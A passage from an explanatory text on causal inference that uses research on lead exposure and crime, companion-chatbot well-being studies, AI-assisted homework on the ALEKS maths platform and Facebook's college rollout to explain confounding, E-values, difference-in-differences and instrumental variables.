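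In Christchurch, lead exposure was associated with more self-reported crime, but Hall notes that the link was no longer significant after adjustment for whether the young people had completed school. Children from troubled homes may both take in more lead and leave school early, in which case the adjustment helps to remove confounding. Alternatively, lead may make learning harder, so that exposed children leave school early and some then turn to crime. School completion would then be a mediator, a step through which lead has its effect, and adjusting for it would remove part of the harm the researchers set out to measure.

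Suppose lead exposure causes ten extra offenders per thousand people, six of them because it made them leave school early. An analysis that adjusts for school completion would report about four. That figure correctly measures lead's effect by other routes, but a reader who took it for the whole effect would miss more than half the harm.

Researchers often cannot tell from the data alone which interpretation is right, because both can produce the same correlations. They have to rely on what they know about the order of events, and the safest factors to adjust for are those settled before exposure began, such as the parents' education. A factor recorded before the exposure was measured may still have been affected by it. Researchers in Dunedin tested the children's IQ at ages seven and nine, before the blood test at 11 but after the children had breathed petrol fumes for years, so lead might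 already have partly affected their IQ. Childhood IQ and blood lead were almost uncorrelated, which makes the problem less serious.

### Character.AI users a year later

The same difficulty affects the most relevant cohort study of companion chatbots so far. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, friends or partners. About 12 months later, 439 of them answered again. Each time, the researchers measured well-being with six questions, as well as how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how readily they confided in them.

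Use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. The estimates were −0.03 or −0.04 SD of well-being for each SD of earlier use, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. There was an indirect association, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who were heavy users at the end had lower well-being at that time. Multiplying these two links gave −0.03 for intensity, so someone 1 SD above average in intensity at the start would be expected to have well-being 0.03 SD lower a year later by this route. The corresponding figures for companionship and confiding were both −0.02.

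Later use and later well-being were measured in the same questionnaire, so the link between them has the same weakness as one found in a one-off survey. For example, by the autumn, a man whose marriage broke down in the spring may be unhappy, see fewer people and talk to a chatbot every night. Adjusting for his well-being a year earlier does not help, because he was fine then. The model also included no test of whether unhappy people went on to use chatbots more.

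Zhang and colleagues argue that chatbots lower well-being mainly by displacing time with other people. At follow-up, heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being. But the researchers measured in-person contact only at follow-up, so it could be a mediator, as they propose, or a confounder, if people who see few friends both feel worse and turn to chatbots. Their estimates also give only weak support for displacement as the main cause. For intensity, the association through in-person contact was −0.02, while the part not explained by contact was −0.06. The larger estimate narrowly missed statistical significance, which does not show that the association is zero.

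To check the timing, the researchers simulated people's use between the two surveys by mixing their earlier and later answers in different proportions. The association between use and well-being stayed negative in every version, but it weakened as the earlier answers made up more of the mix. The simulation adds no new observations, so it cannot show whether the use or the lower well-being came first. The association would be expected to weaken in this way if current mood and current use move together for some other reason, but also if only recent use did harm.

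Another problem is that 63% of the original participants did not return. Around 700 people were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Heavier chatbot users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, with the odds falling by about 37% for each additional standard deviation of chatbot intensity at the start and by about 27% for each additional standard deviation of well-being. The fall in average life satisfaction between the surveys, from 4.99 to 4.41 out of 7, therefore does not measure how the same people changed, because the first average includes many happier people who later left.

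Drop-out could bias the result in either direction. The study would make chatbots look more harmful than they are if heavy users who were thriving stopped answering, and would miss harm if those who were getting worse did. Zhang and colleagues applied a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adds a term based on it to the model. The strongest predictor of returning was how many tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific. For the correction to work well, that number should have no other connection with later well-being. This is doubtful, because people who take many small paid surveys may be short of money or spend their days alone.

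### Whether loneliness or the chatbot comes first

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in four Western countries four times over a year to test whether social chatbot use predicted loneliness and whether loneliness predicted social chatbot use. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people took part and 979 completed all four surveys. Between 26 and 30% of participants used chatbots for social purposes at any one time.

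People who felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question, tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn explains that the broader measure is closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. She may be right, but a result that appears on only one of the two measures could also be chance, and Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is firmer because it appeared on both measures, so at least part of the loneliness among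 users in a survey like Gallup's was probably there before they began.

With three or more surveys, researchers can use a within-person model, which compares people with themselves. The model splits each answer into a person's lasting level and a temporary departure from it. If *x* is the departure in chatbot use and *y* the departure in loneliness, the model estimates

*y*ₜ = *β* *y*ₜ₋₁ + *γ* *x*ₜ₋₁ + error

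where *t* numbers the surveys. The term *γ* shows whether a person who uses a chatbot more than is usual for her is later lonelier than is usual for her. A second equation tests the reverse. Lasting differences between people, such as personality or a poor childhood, drop out even if nobody measured them, but changing circumstances such as a break-up do not.

*The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applies such a model to 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 to 98, surveyed four times between 2011 and 2022. More social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness later (−0.07), and loneliness did not predict later use. The method can fail when there is little data. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which used three surveys, the within-person model did not converge on a solution, so the researchers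 instead used a model that mixes changes within people with lasting differences between them.

Within-person models can miss a slow harm for a more basic reason. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening from age 13 to 18 hardly ever departs from her usual level of use, so her data add almost nothing to the estimate of *γ*. If those years have made her lonelier, the model includes the harm in her lasting level of loneliness, which it leaves out of that estimate.

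### Matching users with similar non-users

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used existing Reddit posts rather than new surveys. They matched 1,984 people who had written about "my Replika", a companion chatbot, with people who had posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, about voice assistants, or about neither. They matched people on how often they posted, which words they used, and how much of their writing showed signs of loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. They then compared each person's posts from the year before their first post in a Replika forum with those from the year after, and compared this change with the change in the matched groups, a method called difference-in-differences.

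Relative to each of the three comparison groups, the share of Replika users' posts that software classed as lonely rose by about half a percentage point, and the share that suggested suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Yuan and colleagues also report that the mean change in lonely language was 0.03 for Replika users and between −0.30 and −0.47 for the other groups, so the gap seems to come mostly from a fall in the comparison groups. They fell possibly because the researchers had matched Replika users with people who had had an unusually lonely year and then returned to normal.

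Matching on a whole year's average also misses what happened just before the first post. Someone whose partner died in the final month would look much like someone with no such loss. The first post may come long after the first conversation with Replika, so the "before" year may include some use of Replika. Because the researchers collected each person's entire Reddit history, the increase may partly reflect people joining forums where members talk about loneliness. The study uses what people wrote at the time instead of relying on their memory, but it is weak evidence that Replika caused the change.

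### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Comparing siblings controls for everything they share, including their parents' income, their street and part of their genes, whether or not researchers measured it. Suppose one of two sisters uses a companion chatbot and the other does not. Their parents' divorce cannot explain a difference between them unless it affected them differently. But something led only one sister to use the chatbot, and she may already have been the lonelier of the two. The sisters also affect each other. If one stops talking at dinner, the other loses company too, and this interference makes the difference between them smaller than the harm.

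When researchers cannot remove a hidden confounder, they can at least calculate how strong it would have to be. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value for this purpose in 2017. For a risk ratio *RR* above 1, the formula is

*E* = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

In Cincinnati, the ratio for violent arrests was 1.5 for each additional 5 micrograms of lead at age six, which gives an E-value of 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5), or about 2.4. To explain away the whole association, a factor the researchers had not already adjusted for, such as violence between the parents, would have to be at least 2.4 times as common among the more exposed children and multiply the rate of violent arrests by at least 2.4. If it were weaker in one respect, it would have to be stronger in the other. But the data were also compatible with a ratio as low as 1.1, for which the E-value is 1.4. A much weaker confounder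 could therefore make the result compatible with no effect, and it is easy to imagine one of that strength in poor districts where the worst housing and the worst family troubles may go together.

Small effects have low E-values. A common approximation converts a difference of *d* standard deviations into a risk ratio of *e*^(0.91*d*). A harm of 0.2 SD becomes a ratio of 1.2, with an E-value of 1.7. The indirect association of 0.03 SD among Character.AI users becomes a ratio of 1.03, with an E-value of 1.2, so a hidden factor that was 20% more common among heavy users and raised the risk of low well-being by 20% could account for all of it. A recent bereavement or job loss could easily be that strong. Recruiting ten times as many users would make the estimate more precise but would not rule out such a confounder.

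## Natural experiments in the lead and crime dispute

A natural experiment is an event or rule outside the researcher's control that changes exposure for some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If a pipeline's route, rather than parents' income or marriages, determines how much lead children breathe in, even unmeasured confounders should be about equally common among children with more and less exposure. Economists call the search for such variation causal identification. For lead and crime, they have found useful variation in petrol pipelines, railway maps, busy roads and blood-test results.

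### Places that lost their lead at different speeds

Reyes used the removal of lead from American petrol as a natural experiment. The federal Environmental Protection Agency set limits for oil companies rather than states, so no state government chose how fast the lead in its petrol fell. Lead content varied between states because pipelines carried different petrol to different regions, and drivers in some states bought more of the high-lead premium grades. In 1975, a gallon of regular leaded petrol contained 1.85 grams of lead in Nebraska and 2.30 grams in Mississippi.

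Her simplest analysis, a difference-in-differences, compared the change in violent crime in the third of states where petrol lead fell most in the 1970s with the change in the third where it fell least. Between 1992 and 1997, as children born during the phase-out reached the peak age for offending, violent crime fell by 24.5% in the first group and 10.0% in the second, a difference of 14.5 percentage points. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effects of any lasting difference between the groups, such as one having more big cities, and of anything that lowered crime equally everywhere. It also removes the effects of nationwide changes in how police recorded crime, which are a serious problem for the national curve.

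The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that crime would have changed by the same percentage in both groups if their lead had fallen equally. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether crime in the two groups moved together before the exposure could have had an effect. Reyes found no consistent difference between them before 1990. Over the whole period from 1960, however, crime rose and fell more steeply in the states with large changes in lead. This fits her hypothesis, since lead had probably also risen more there, but crime in those states may swing more for other reasons. Aizer and Currie (2017), in *Lead and Juvenile Delinquency*, point out that California removed lead ahead of the federal schedule, legalised abortion early and had an early rise and fall in the crack trade. Property crime fell by 12.4 points more in the states where lead fell most, but Reyes's fuller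 analysis found no effect of lead on property crime, so something besides lead was probably lowering crime in those states.

The fuller analysis covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1985 to 2002, or 918 state-years. Reyes estimated how much lead people of offending age had been exposed to as small children, correcting for people who had since moved to another state. She then adjusted for each state's usual level of crime, each year's national level, and other possible causes such as police numbers, prisons, unemployment and abortion. The elasticity of violent crime with respect to childhood lead was 0.79, so 1% less lead would mean about 0.8% less violent crime. The table gives her estimates for several versions of the analysis, with 95% ranges calculated from her standard errors.

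| Version of the analysis | Elasticity of violent crime | Elasticity of murder |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 0.79 (−0.01 to 1.58) | 0.37 (−0.80 to 1.54) |
| Without New York, California and the District of Columbia | 1.15 (0.51 to 1.78) | 1.08 (0.30 to 1.85) |
| Comparing only states in the same region | 1.81 (0.90 to 2.73) | 1.89 (0.44 to 3.34) |
| Allowing each state its own steady trend | 0.24 (−1.24 to 1.72) | 0.53 (−0.71 to 1.78) |
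| No correction for people who moved | 0.45 (−0.16 to 1.06) | 0.17 (−0.77 to 1.11) |

The result for murder depends mainly on whether the analysis includes New York and the District of Columbia. Reyes suggests that crack, gangs and guns had an unusually large influence on murder there, which is plausible, but she had no measure of them to test this. The estimate for violent crime falls to 0.24 when the analysis relaxes the assumption of parallel trends by allowing each state its own trend. The range around that estimate is too wide to refute the main result, but the change shows that without the assumption, the data cannot separate the effect of lead from a state's own long-term trend.

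Reyes calculated that the removal of lead lowered violent crime by 56% between 1992 and 2002, a period in which violent crime fell by 34%. She attributed a further 29% decline to legal abortion and 23% to other known factors, so if her estimates are right, unknown factors must have pushed crime up by 74%. This is possible, but the estimated declines add up to about three times the actual fall, which suggests that at least one of the estimates is too high.

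States are large, and lead varied greatly within them. In *Understanding How Low Levels of Early Lead Exposure Affect Children's Life Trajectories*, Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling (2020) used much finer data from Sweden, following 800,000 children from birth to adulthood as leaded petrol disappeared. According to Mother Jones, the Swedish environment agency tracks heavy metals in the air by sampling moss across a nationwide grid. The researchers could therefore estimate local lead exposure and link it to each person's school and crime records, though the estimates were for places rather than for the lead in each child's blood. They found that even low exposure affected adult outcomes, more so for boys, and that changes in non-cognitive skills explained a sizeable share of the effect on crime. The assumption of parallel trends would fail here if, for example, schools improved faster in the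 districts where lead fell most.

An earlier version, *Early lead exposure and outcomes in adulthood*, reports that the relationship became much weaker below certain thresholds. The same reduction in lead therefore helped heavily exposed children more than others, and an estimate from a period of high exposure may not apply to a period of low exposure. This differs from the pattern for IQ described earlier, where the loss per microgram was greatest at low levels, so researchers cannot assume that an exposure affects every outcome in the same way.

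### Lead pipes and the distance to a refinery

Feigenbaum and Muller (2016), in *Lead exposure and violent crime in the early twentieth century*, studied a much older source of lead, water pipes. By 1897, many American cities had lead water pipes, while others used iron. Across 545 cities, homicide between 1921 and 1936 was 24% higher where the pipes contained lead (95% range roughly 10 to 41%), after adjustment for region, population density, literacy and other differences. Nearly everyone in a city drank the same water, so comparing cities avoids the usual problem that poor families within a city get the most lead.

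But cities chose their own pipes. Lead cost more than iron but lasted longer and could bend around obstacles, so richer and better-educated cities may have been more likely to buy it. If those cities also had less violence for other reasons, the 24% estimate would be too low.

To deal with this, Feigenbaum and Muller used an instrumental variable, which is a factor that shifts exposure and affects the outcome only through that exposure. Theirs was the distance by rail to the nearest of 14 lead refineries and smelters. Pipes were expensive to transport, so for each further 100 miles a city was about 10 percentage points less likely to have lead pipes. In its simplest form, the method divides one difference by another:

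effect of lead pipes = (change in homicide per 100 miles) / (change in the share of cities with lead pipes per 100 miles)

The estimate was 1.02 on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.8 times as many homicides in cities with lead pipes. In this simple formula, that corresponds to dividing a fall in homicide of about 10% by a fall of 0.10 in the share of cities with lead pipes, both for each additional 100 miles.

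The method needs an instrument that clearly changes exposure, and a city's distance from a refinery did so. About 90% of cities with a refinery nearby had lead pipes, compared with half of those around 200 miles away. The method also requires that distance was connected with homicide only through the pipes. Economists call this the exclusion restriction, and data alone cannot prove it.

Pollution from the refineries could make it fail, because children nearby may have breathed in lead whatever their pipes were made of. This kind of pollution is very local. In Torreón, Mexico, in 2001, nearly half the children living within a mile of a smelter had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, compared with fewer than 3% of those living more than four miles away. When Feigenbaum and Muller left out all cities within 10 miles of a refinery, the estimate fell from 2.8 to 2.6 times as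 many homicides, and leaving out those within 20 miles lowered it to 2.4. Pollution from refineries therefore explains little of the result.

Industry is harder to rule out as an explanation. Companies built refineries near their customers, such as the jewellery makers of Newark, and cities in industrial districts may have been more violent for reasons unrelated to lead. Feigenbaum and Muller adjusted for the share of workers in manufacturing, but that measure does not distinguish a steel town from a shirt-making town. Lead paint may also have been cheaper near a refinery. In that case the estimate would still reflect harm from lead, but would wrongly attribute all of it to water pipes.

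Even a weak alternative route matters, because the formula divides by only 0.10, which makes any error about ten times larger. Suppose that lead pipes were harmless and that homicide fell by 2% for each additional 100 miles because industry thinned out. The method would then produce an estimate that lead pipes raised homicide by about 22%, nearly all of the original estimate. To produce the full 2.8-fold increase, the other route would have to lower homicide by about 10% per 100 miles, which is less likely but not absurd.

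Feigenbaum and Muller treat the larger figure as an upper bound and think the true effect probably lies between the two estimates. This assumes that 24% is not itself too high. They tested that possibility using the acidity of the water, since acidic water dissolves more lead from pipes. In cities with lead pipes, a fall of one unit in pH (more acidic water) went with about 10% more homicides, although the data were also just compatible with no effect. Cities with iron pipes are a good falsification test because the supposed cause cannot operate there, so acidity should have made no difference. Yet the same fall in pH went with about 15% *fewer* homicides in those cities, and Feigenbaum and Muller know of no explanation. The difference between lead and iron cities is statistically clear, but more than half of it comes from the iron cities, where there should have been no effect.

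They also examined other causes of death. Poorer cities would be expected to have more deaths from tuberculosis and typhoid, but cities with lead pipes did not. They did have more deaths from cirrhosis and infant diarrhoea, both of which earlier research had linked to lead. Unexpectedly, they also had about 17% more deaths from scarlet fever and 8% more from influenza. Both diseases spread in crowds, and lead cities were larger and denser, so the adjustment for crowding may have been incomplete. But deaths from measles and whooping cough, which also spread in crowds, were not clearly higher, and among some 30 causes of death one or two would be expected to differ by chance. These comparisons make poverty an unlikely explanation for the higher homicide rate but do not rule out other differences between the cities.

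### Busy roads in Rhode Island

Aizer and Currie linked blood tests, school records and juvenile detention records for about 120,000 children born in Rhode Island between 1990 and 2004. Over 70% of children there had a lead test by 18 months, compared with 22 to 30% nationally, so the sample is not limited to children whose doctors already suspected lead poisoning.

The tests were inaccurate at low lead levels: the official standard allowed an error of 4 micrograms per decilitre, and the average child had only 3.8. Random errors make a real effect look smaller. Most children had several tests, so Aizer and Currie used one test as an instrument for another. A random error in one test does not predict the error in the next, so this method relies only on differences that appear in both. For boys, the estimated increase in the chance of detention rose from 0.35 to 0.56 percentage points per microgram.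 The method corrects for measurement error but not for confounding by poverty, which can raise the readings on both tests.

To address confounding, Aizer and Currie used the combination of traffic and birth year as their instrument. Lead from exhaust had mostly fallen within 25 to 50 metres of the road, and it stayed in the soil for years after the switch to unleaded petrol. Among children born in 1990, those beside busy roads had clearly more lead in their blood than others in the same small neighbourhood. The gap had almost closed for children born in 2004, as the soil lost its lead. In effect, they tested whether behaviour improved more among children beside busy roads than among their neighbours.

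This design combines an instrumental variable with a difference-in-differences, so it needs the assumptions of both. It remains valid if living beside a busy road harms children in other ways, provided that those other harms did not shrink over the same years. That assumption would fail if better-off families moved in or if cleaner engines reduced other kinds of pollution. Aizer and Currie found that the gaps in race, family income and mothers' education between high- and low-traffic homes stayed fairly constant. Birth weight, which responds to air pollution, did not improve more near busy roads. These findings support the assumption, although birth weight reflects conditions during pregnancy and is weaker evidence about the years afterwards.

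With the traffic instrument, each additional microgram of lead per decilitre raised a boy's chance of ever being suspended from school by 2.7 percentage points, from an average of 25%, and his chance of detention by 1.3 points, from an average of 1.8%. There was no clear effect on detention for girls. The relative increase in boys' detention was between 27 and 74% per microgram, depending on the instrument. The journal version, *Lead and Juvenile Delinquency* (2019), gives increases of 6% for boys' suspensions and 57% for detention. Its sibling comparisons suggest that family disadvantage had not biased the simpler estimates.

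### Children on either side of a cut-off

Some rules give help to everyone above a cut-off and to nobody below it. Suppose a child qualifies for help with a blood lead level of 10 or more. A child who tests at 10.2 gets help and one who tests at 9.8 does not, although the two hardly differ and a laboratory error could easily have reversed their places. Researchers can then compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it, almost as if help had been assigned at random. This assumes that nothing else relevant changes at the cut-off, so the comparison fails if the same number also triggers some other benefit. It also fails if people can influence which side they fall on, for instance if worried parents keep asking for new tests until one is high enough.

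Billings and Schnepel (2018), in *Life after Lead*, made this kind of comparison in Charlotte, North Carolina, between children who qualified for help based on two blood tests and similar children who did not. The help included removing lead from the home, medical and nutritional checks, and referrals to public assistance. They found that this help could largely reverse the bad outcomes that earlier research had associated with lead. Chicago Policy Review's *New Evidence on the Effectiveness of Early Interventions for Children* (2019) puts the cost at about $5,200 per child and reports that the benefits, from less crime and better schooling, passed a preliminary cost-benefit test.

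Their comparison included children more than a fraction of a microgram from the cut-off, so it depends on the two groups being alike in other respects. The most obvious difference is that the children who qualified had more lead and should have done worse without help, which would make the help look less effective than it was. The gap would also have narrowed if some families of the other children had already cleaned up their homes.

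The study is strong evidence that the help worked, but weaker evidence that lead causes crime. Every child in the comparison had been exposed to lead, and only the help differed. That help included better food, closer medical attention and public assistance, which might keep a poor child out of trouble even if lead had no effect on behaviour. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare children who received only lead removal with children who received only the other services.

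### Whom the estimates describe

Brookings' *New evidence that lead exposure increases crime* argued that three papers with very different comparison groups all pointed to big increases in criminal behaviour. Their agreement on the direction of the effect is valuable because a flaw in the study that used railway distances in 1900 could not explain the result from the study that used Rhode Island roads. But the studies measure effects on different people at different levels of lead, so even if they are all right, they don't give a single figure for the country.

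An instrument gives the effect on the people whose exposure it changed. In Rhode Island, these were mainly children living beside busy roads, many of them poor. The average blood lead of all children in the state fell by 3.2 micrograms between the 1990 and 2004 births. If every boy's risk of detention had fallen by 1.3 percentage points per microgram, the total drop would be about 4 points, more than twice the average detention rate of 1.8%. The estimate may be right or too high for boys beside busy roads, but it is unlikely to hold for every boy in the state. Similarly, a study of teenagers who began using a companion chatbot only because it came installed on their phones would provide little evidence about those who looked for one because they were lonely.

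A result from near a cut-off also applies only to the children near it. Suppose that 5% of children have high lead levels, and that removing one microgram lowers their risk of offending by 2 percentage points but lowers everyone else's by only 0.1. A study of the highly exposed children would correctly find a drop of 2 points, but the average over all children would be 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.2 points. The thresholds that Grönqvist and colleagues found in Sweden make such a gap plausible. If an exposure instead does most of its harm at low levels, as lead seems to for IQ, a study of highly exposed children would understate the benefit of removing a microgram from everyone else.

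### Why a sound design can be imprecise

Natural experiments reduce bias by discarding most of the variation in exposure and keeping only the part that a pipeline, a railway or a rule produced. This makes the results less precise. As a rough guide,

SE with an instrument ≈ SE without it / |*r*|

where SE is the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty of an estimate, and *r* is the correlation between the instrument and the exposure. If *r* is 0.25, the standard error is four times as large, and a study would need 16 times as many people to regain its former precision. Feigenbaum and Muller's standard error rose about fourfold, from 0.064 to 0.257, when they used distance as an instrument. The effect of lead pipes could then be anything from 1.7 to 4.6 times as many homicides, even if every assumption held.

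Large samples do not always give precise estimates. Aizer and Currie studied about 120,000 children, but so few ended up in detention that the estimates of lead's effect on detention remained uncertain. Reyes's 918 observations came from only 51 places, and a state's crime rate is close to its rate the year before, so they provided less information than 918 independent observations would have.

Imprecision can also make published effects too large. With Reyes's standard error of 0.40, an estimated elasticity has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true elasticity were 0.4, a study with the same standard error could reach significance only by overestimating the effect about twofold.

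## Natural experiments with platforms and AI systems

Lead reached different towns and states in different amounts and at different times, so economists could compare them. OpenAI released ChatGPT to most of the world on a single day in November 2022. Researchers looking for natural experiments with AI have therefore had to find other differences in exposure, such as those between homework that a chatbot can do and homework that it can't, or between websites that banned AI-written text and similar ones that allowed it.

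### Word problems and graph problems

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), the most informative study of this kind so far, uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online platform on which more than four million students a year learn mathematics. Because every student could use a chatbot after 2022, the study compares kinds of problem instead of kinds of student. A word problem, such as one about mixing two solutions, consists entirely of text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, so there is nothing to paste.

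Comparing the two kinds of problem partly avoids the difficulty Rose described, in which everyone has the same exposure. If students had become quicker or the platform had changed, they should have spent less time on both kinds. If they were handing work to chatbots, the time should have fallen mainly for word problems.

The records cover about 3.2 million learning interactions between 2015 and 2025, from Grade 5 (age 10 or 11) to college algebra. For every topic in every quarter of a year, Rismanchian and colleagues averaged the logarithm of the time that students spent. They then estimated

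*Y*ⱼₜ = *a*ⱼ + *b*ₜ + *β* *S*ⱼ *T*ₜ + error

where *Y*ⱼₜ is the average for topic *j* in quarter *t*. The term *a*ⱼ allows for some topics always taking longer than others, and *b*ₜ for anything that affects all topics in the same quarter. *S*ⱼ is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, while *T*ₜ is 0 before ChatGPT and then counts the quarters since its release. This is a difference-in-differences in which the two groups are kinds of problem and the gap between them can grow gradually.

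For college students, *β* was −0.0284, so time on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, that compounds to a fall of about 27% (1 − *e*^(11 × −0.0284)). Time on graph problems hardly changed. The fall was larger in high school, much smaller in middle school and undetectable in Grade 5, which makes sense if older students do more of their work alone.

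The 26.9% estimate is the end point of a decline that the model assumes is steady. If the model instead allows only a single drop when ChatGPT appeared, the estimate is 10%. An S-shaped decline gives 27%, and a more flexible curve gives 42%. All four estimates show a decline, but its size is less certain than the decimal place in 26.9% implies.

Questionnaires would probably have missed the change. After ChatGPT appeared, surveys of high school students found little or no rise in the share who admitted to cheating. Rismanchian and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

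### Students with and without a supervisor

ALEKS also runs a placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student may take. Some students take the test under supervision at a testing centre, and others take it alone at home. Supervision makes it hard to consult a chatbot, so if chatbots caused the faster work, supervised students should not have sped up. Rismanchian and colleagues checked this with 12.2 million response times.

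| Setting | Outcome | Change for word problems relative to graph problems | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, college | Time | −26.9% | −34.2 to −19.0% |
| Coursework, high school | Time | −31.3% | −37.3 to −25.4% |
| Coursework, middle school | Time | −9.0% | −14.9 to −2.9% |
| Coursework, Grade 5 | Time | −1.3% | −8.8 to +6.7% |
| Placement test, unsupervised | Time | −11.6% | −16.3 to −6.5% |
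| Placement test, supervised | Time | 0.0% | −3.0 to +3.1% |
| Retention questions, supervised | Odds of a correct answer | −25% | −44 to −2% |

This is a strong falsification test because it rules out most rival explanations. Better teaching, easier wording or growing familiarity with the website would have made supervised students faster too. Any other cause would have to affect word problems more than graph problems, begin around the end of 2022 and disappear under supervision. The result for supervised students is also precise enough to rule out a fall of 11.6%, so a lack of data does not explain the missing effect. Colleges decide who takes the exam under supervision, and the two groups may differ in other ways, but it is hard to think of a difference that would produce this pattern without AI. The falsification test applies only to the placement exam, because the researchers had no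 supervised coursework with which to check the larger falls.

Spending less time on a problem isn't a harm if the student learns just as much. To see whether students had learned less, Rismanchian and colleagues used retention questions in the placement test, which most students retake after a period of practice. The software chooses most questions based on how well the student is doing, but it assigns one in 30 regardless. The researchers used only those, which gave them 6,698 supervised answers from late 2020 to the end of 2025. Over eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems (an odds ratio of 0.75). If 60% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, about 53% did. The odds ratio's range of 0.56 to 0.98 corresponds to between 46% and just under 60%.

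Among unsupervised students, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI explains both this rise and the fall among supervised students. That claim is too strong, because the two changes need not have the same cause. Students who consult a chatbot during an unsupervised test will score better whether or not they know less mathematics. The fall among supervised students could have a separate cause. For instance, students who reached college after 2022 may have been weaker readers because of the pandemic and struggled more with word problems. Their unchanged response times are some evidence against this, since weak readers should take longer, although they might also give up sooner. The study is therefore strong evidence that students use chatbots to do word problems, but considerably weaker evidence that they know less mathematics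 as a result.

The retention result is also fragile. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" 1,000 times, 5.6% of the shuffles produced a change at least as large as the real one. The figure was 2.7% when they shuffled labels only among questions of similar difficulty. If knowledge is assumed to have fallen in a single step instead of gradually, the odds ratio is 0.82, with a range of about 0.66 to 1.01. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

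The researchers did not observe AI use directly. The coursework and placement records also come from different groups of students, so the researchers could not check whether the students who rushed their homework were the ones who later forgot the material. Before ChatGPT, college and high school students had been getting slower at word problems relative to graph problems, by roughly 0.7% and 0.5% a quarter respectively. This drift is in the opposite direction to the later fall, so it cannot easily explain it. If the drift would have continued without ChatGPT, the true falls were larger, at 36% and 37%. But the two kinds of problem did not always move in parallel, and the researchers concede that the earlier movements look partly cyclical.

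Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. It isn't obvious which result would suit the company, but someone independent should still repeat the analysis. The researchers offer anonymised data on request.

Comparing two kinds of problem cannot reveal a harm that affects both. If chatbots made students give up more easily on mathematics in general, students would do worse on graph problems too, and the comparison would miss the harm. The comparison will also become less useful as AI systems get better at reading images and operating a web browser, because students will then be able to use them for graph problems.

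### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook reached colleges at different times, which allows a comparison between places that ChatGPT's release did not. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges over the next two and a half years. Only people with an email address from a participating college could join. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) estimated when Facebook arrived at each of 775 colleges, largely from archived copies of its front page. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a survey that asked students the same questions about their mental health from 2000 to 2008.

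A difference-in-differences study of Facebook's rollout compared changes in student mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). The researchers calculated that this was equivalent to 2 more students in every 100 having depression, on top of the 25 who already had it. This effect is a good example of a diffuse harm, and detecting it took several hundred thousand survey responses.

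The survey did not ask who used Facebook. This matters less when looking for a population-wide harm, because the estimate covers everyone at the college, including students who never joined but whose friends did. It combines the effects of using Facebook and of being around people who use it, but cannot separate them. About 85% of students had a profile by September 2005. If only the remaining 15% had been harmed, the harm would have had to be about 0.57 SD for each of them, which Braghieri and colleagues consider implausible.

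They also estimated that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. The estimate assumes that Facebook's effect stayed the same for 15 years and did not build up with longer use. The second assumption is doubtful because, in their own results, the harm seemed to grow the longer Facebook had been available, so the 24% is best treated as an illustration.

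The main objection is that Facebook did not choose colleges at random. It began with elite universities and reached community colleges last. Eckles (2023), who had previously worked for Facebook and Twitter, points out in the commentary *thefacebook and mental health trends* that students in the first group of colleges already had worse mental health than those in the last, by about as much as the estimated effect. The study relies heavily on comparing colleges like Harvard with community colleges. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD, with a range of about −0.02 to 0.14, and leaving out the last group also makes the result statistically insignificant.

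A gap in starting depression rates can bias a difference-in-differences estimate, even though the method subtracts that gap. Suppose depression rises by a tenth everywhere for reasons unrelated to Facebook, from 30 to 33% at the elite universities and from 20 to 22% at the community colleges. The increase is 3 percentage points in the first group and 2 in the second, so the method would wrongly count the extra point as an effect of Facebook.

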